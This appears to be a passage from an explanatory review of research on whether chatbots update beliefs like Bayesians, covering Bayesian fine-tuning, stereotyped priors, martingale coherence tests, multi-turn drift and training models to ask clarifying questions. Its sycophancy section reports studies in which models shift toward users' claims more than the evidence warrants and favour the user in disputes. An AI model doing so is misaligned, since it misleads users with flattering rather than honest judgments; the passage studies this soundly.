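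*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of the trained copies of Gemma. The copy trained on Bayesian answers made the same choice as the exact assistant 84% of the time, and the copy trained on correct answers did so 69% of the time. When the Bayesian-trained copy chose differently, it gave an average probability of 52% to the exact assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The researchers could also read approximate beliefs about the user from the network's middle layers. In the copy trained on correct answers, these beliefs contained more information than its recommendations used. Transplanting the Bayesian-trained copy's beliefs into this copy improved its choices, but not to the Bayesian-trained copy's level. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both the beliefs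 and how the model used them to choose.

### Treating everyone as a typical user

The untrained models did much better with real people than with simulated users. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models made good recommendations after one round but did not improve afterwards. Most people like cheap flights, so a model can do well by assuming that everyone does. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60% when the simulated users had the preferences that real people reported.

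The models relied on a stereotype about travellers in general, since they had no information about who each user was. Gemma was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from this stereotype, and in one example it kept favouring preferences that the user's choices had already ruled out. Someone who likes long flights would keep getting recommendations for short ones.

The prior is only a small part of this problem. The researchers gave Gemma's lopsided prior to the Bayesian assistant, then trained Gemma on the assistant's answers. Final accuracy was only slightly lower than with an even prior, because five choices were usually enough to correct a bad first guess. So a chatbot can reasonably start with a stereotype, as long as it drops the stereotype when the evidence goes against it.

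The exact assistant did worse with real people than the networks that had learned to imitate it, which were less strict about mistakes. The exact assistant assumes that users never make a mistake, so a single careless choice makes it rule out the user's true preferences for good. But people's choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. If each choice matches independently with probability 0.6, the true preferences survive all five rounds for only 8% of users.

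### Tests of coherence

Comparing a language model with an exact Bayesian observer requires an agreed prior and likelihood. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided this requirement by testing the martingale property, which every Bayesian's predictions must satisfy, whatever the prior, when the order of the observations does not matter. Under this property, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions they expect to make after seeing more data.

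Suppose a cook has made sandwiches on three days out of four, and every long-run rate of sandwich-making was equally likely beforehand. The probability of a sandwich on the fifth day is (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2) = 2/3. A sandwich that day would raise the prediction for the sixth day to 5/7, and a soup would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average prediction is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before. An assistant that changed its average prediction by imagining the cook's next few lunches would be treating made-up lunches as evidence.

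Falck and colleagues showed models a list of random outcomes, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the average drifted. With 50 binary outcomes and continuations of 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. More models drifted when the continuations were 100 outcomes long. Most models also failed the test on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed it on short descriptions of patients. The older GPT-3 did better than GPT-4 on the binary outcomes. Falck and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may explain the difference, in which case the cause would be the training objective.

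Long continuations make the test harder to pass. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, so the researchers based their conclusions on short continuations where they could. Passing the test also proves little, since a model that always predicts 50% satisfies the rule without learning anything. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the rule directly to a model's predicted probabilities, which makes it easier to distinguish a change of belief from random variation in sampling. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses a different measure and finds that larger and more capable models, tested before any training as chatbots, update more coherently.

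### Moving too far, and towards the user

Larger models can also update too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 a series of coin flips and asked them to predict the next one. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the exact probability of another head is 76 ÷ 102, or 0.75. Small models tended to stay too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A chatbot's training may contribute to the larger models' error, because a model rewarded for picking the right answer does best by always picking heads here, however unsure it is.

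In another task, the models had to infer from a user's film ratings which of four types of viewer the user was, then predict the user's rating for a new film. Larger models identified the type more reliably, but their predictions did not consistently improve as well. Gemma had similar difficulty turning preferences into flight recommendations.

A user's stated opinion is evidence, so a chatbot should give it some weight. Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that last night's stew is safe to eat, and users make such a claim twice as often when it is true as when it is false. Hearing the claim should raise the probability to 0.33. A chatbot that moves to 0.8 treats the claim as eight times stronger evidence than it is. "I'd rather have soup" deserves far more weight, because people seldom misreport what they want for lunch. A chatbot should therefore be easier to persuade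 about a user's wishes than about whether the stew is safe. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a Bayesian assessment of sycophancy that can separate justified changes of mind from excessive ones.

Samanta and colleagues found that models judging personal disputes from an online forum favoured the user more when they took part in a simulated conversation than when they only read the same evidence. Bayes' rule does not justify this difference, because taking part in the conversation adds no evidence about who was at fault. Limited inference is also an unlikely cause, because the model has the same facts in both cases. The difference fits better with training that rewards replies for pleasing the user, such as training on a reward model that has learned sycophancy, but the experiment did not compare models with and without that training.

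### Losing track over many turns

If an assistant gave each remark 90% of the weight of the next one, a remark from 20 turns ago would have only about 12% of the weight of the latest (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). However long the conversation, all the remarks together would count for less than ten remarks at full weight. The assistant would therefore be too easily swayed by a passing whim and never become sure of a lasting preference. Filbry and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models do weigh evidence by its position in the conversation.

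There is less direct evidence about preferences. Qiu and colleagues extended the flight task from 5 to 30 rounds, and Gemma did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. This could mean that Gemma forgot earlier rounds, or that it learned little from any of them. In the coin task, Samanta and colleagues presented the same flips either all at once or one per turn. The smaller models' predictions differed visibly between the two formats, and the difference shrank as models grew. Part of the error therefore comes from handling a long exchange rather than from the evidence itself.

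### Why chatbots answer instead of asking

Chatbots often guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that the usual way of collecting ratings causes this. Raters compare single replies, so they never see the better answer that a clarifying question would have led to.

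Training a language model on ratings of single replies gives no value to learning what the user wants, because it ignores the rest of the conversation. Suppose half the people who ask for a lunch recipe want a sandwich and half want soup. A reply that guesses is worth 0.5 on average. Asking which they want leads to help worth 0.9, after deducting 0.1 for the interruption, but a rater who judges only that reply may score it 0 because it contains no recipe. QMDP, the planning shortcut that assumes uncertainty will vanish after one step, scores the question correctly at 0.9 because it counts the help that follows.

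Zhang and colleagues instead scored each clarifying question by the answer it led to. They used factual questions that people had interpreted in different ways, such as questions about "football". A simulated user with one interpretation in mind replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answered the original question. The table shows how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

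| What the model does | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after training on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with rewards for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with rewards for final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, with rewards for final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

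Models rewarded for final answers scored 4 to 6 points higher than models rewarded for single replies. However, some of the benefit of asking may come from hints, because the simulated user knew the correct answer. Asking also helped with unambiguous questions, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow down the possibilities. The models that could choose whether to ask asked in 56 to 61% of cases and gained much less.

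Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, their program simulates several turns of what might follow, with another language model playing the user. It then scores the whole conversation:

score = success at the task − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity

The reply's reward is the average score over these simulated futures. This planning ahead happens only during training, so the finished chatbot replies without simulating anything. The table compares the original Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same model instructed to ask questions, and a version trained on these rewards.

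| Task | Original | Told to ask | Trained on later turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents, similarity to the intended text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that pass their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The model given instructions sometimes asked unnecessary questions. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with a chatbot, training on later turns raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Ratings of interactivity rose much more than task success, but that larger gain is less impressive because interactivity was part of the reward.

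In both studies, networks of the same size asked better questions once training rewarded what happened later in the conversation, so the failure to ask comes mainly from the training objective. But the value this training assigns to a question depends on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one. A chatbot trained with patient simulated users who always answer clearly will probably ask people in a hurry too many questions.

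### When more reasoning helps

In the flight task, Qiu and colleagues told Gemma to estimate the user's preference for each feature and think step by step, but its recommendations were about as accurate as before. They should have improved if amortised inference fails because the network answers too quickly. Zhang and colleagues tried a step-by-step prompt for deciding when to ask a question. With Llama 2, the final answers scored 15.6, compared with 23.4 when the decision was random.

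Reasoning can even make beliefs less reliable. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared models' opinions before and after reasoning about forecasts, contested moral and political views, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A Bayesian's starting opinion should not predict how that opinion will change. But if beliefs of 0.7 rise to 0.75 on average and beliefs of 0.3 fall to 0.25, reasoning is reinforcing the initial opinion. The paper found this pattern to be widespread, including in GPT-4o and Llama 4.

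The same pattern could appear without any fault in the reasoning if the model's first answer was underconfident. If claims that a model rates at 0.7 are true 90% of the time, good reasoning should raise its confidence. But He and colleagues found that stronger hardening was associated with less accurate forecasts, which is evidence against this explanation.

Newer models trained to reason at length follow Bayes' rule more closely. Filbry and colleagues tested models on invented classes of protein, fixing the prior and the statistical rules that link each class to experimental results. Without reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in the simpler cases and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also write and run programs, they closely approximated posteriors for which no formula exists. The inference is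 then no longer amortised, because the model works out each case afresh.

This does not conflict with the hardness theorems, because the protein task has a short list of classes and its difficulty is an integral that a simulation can estimate, not a search through 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The researchers also supplied the prior and the likelihood, whereas a chatbot talking to a cook has to supply both itself. If it assumes that the cook never acts on impulse, even a program with no errors will report with confidence that the cook loves biscuits.
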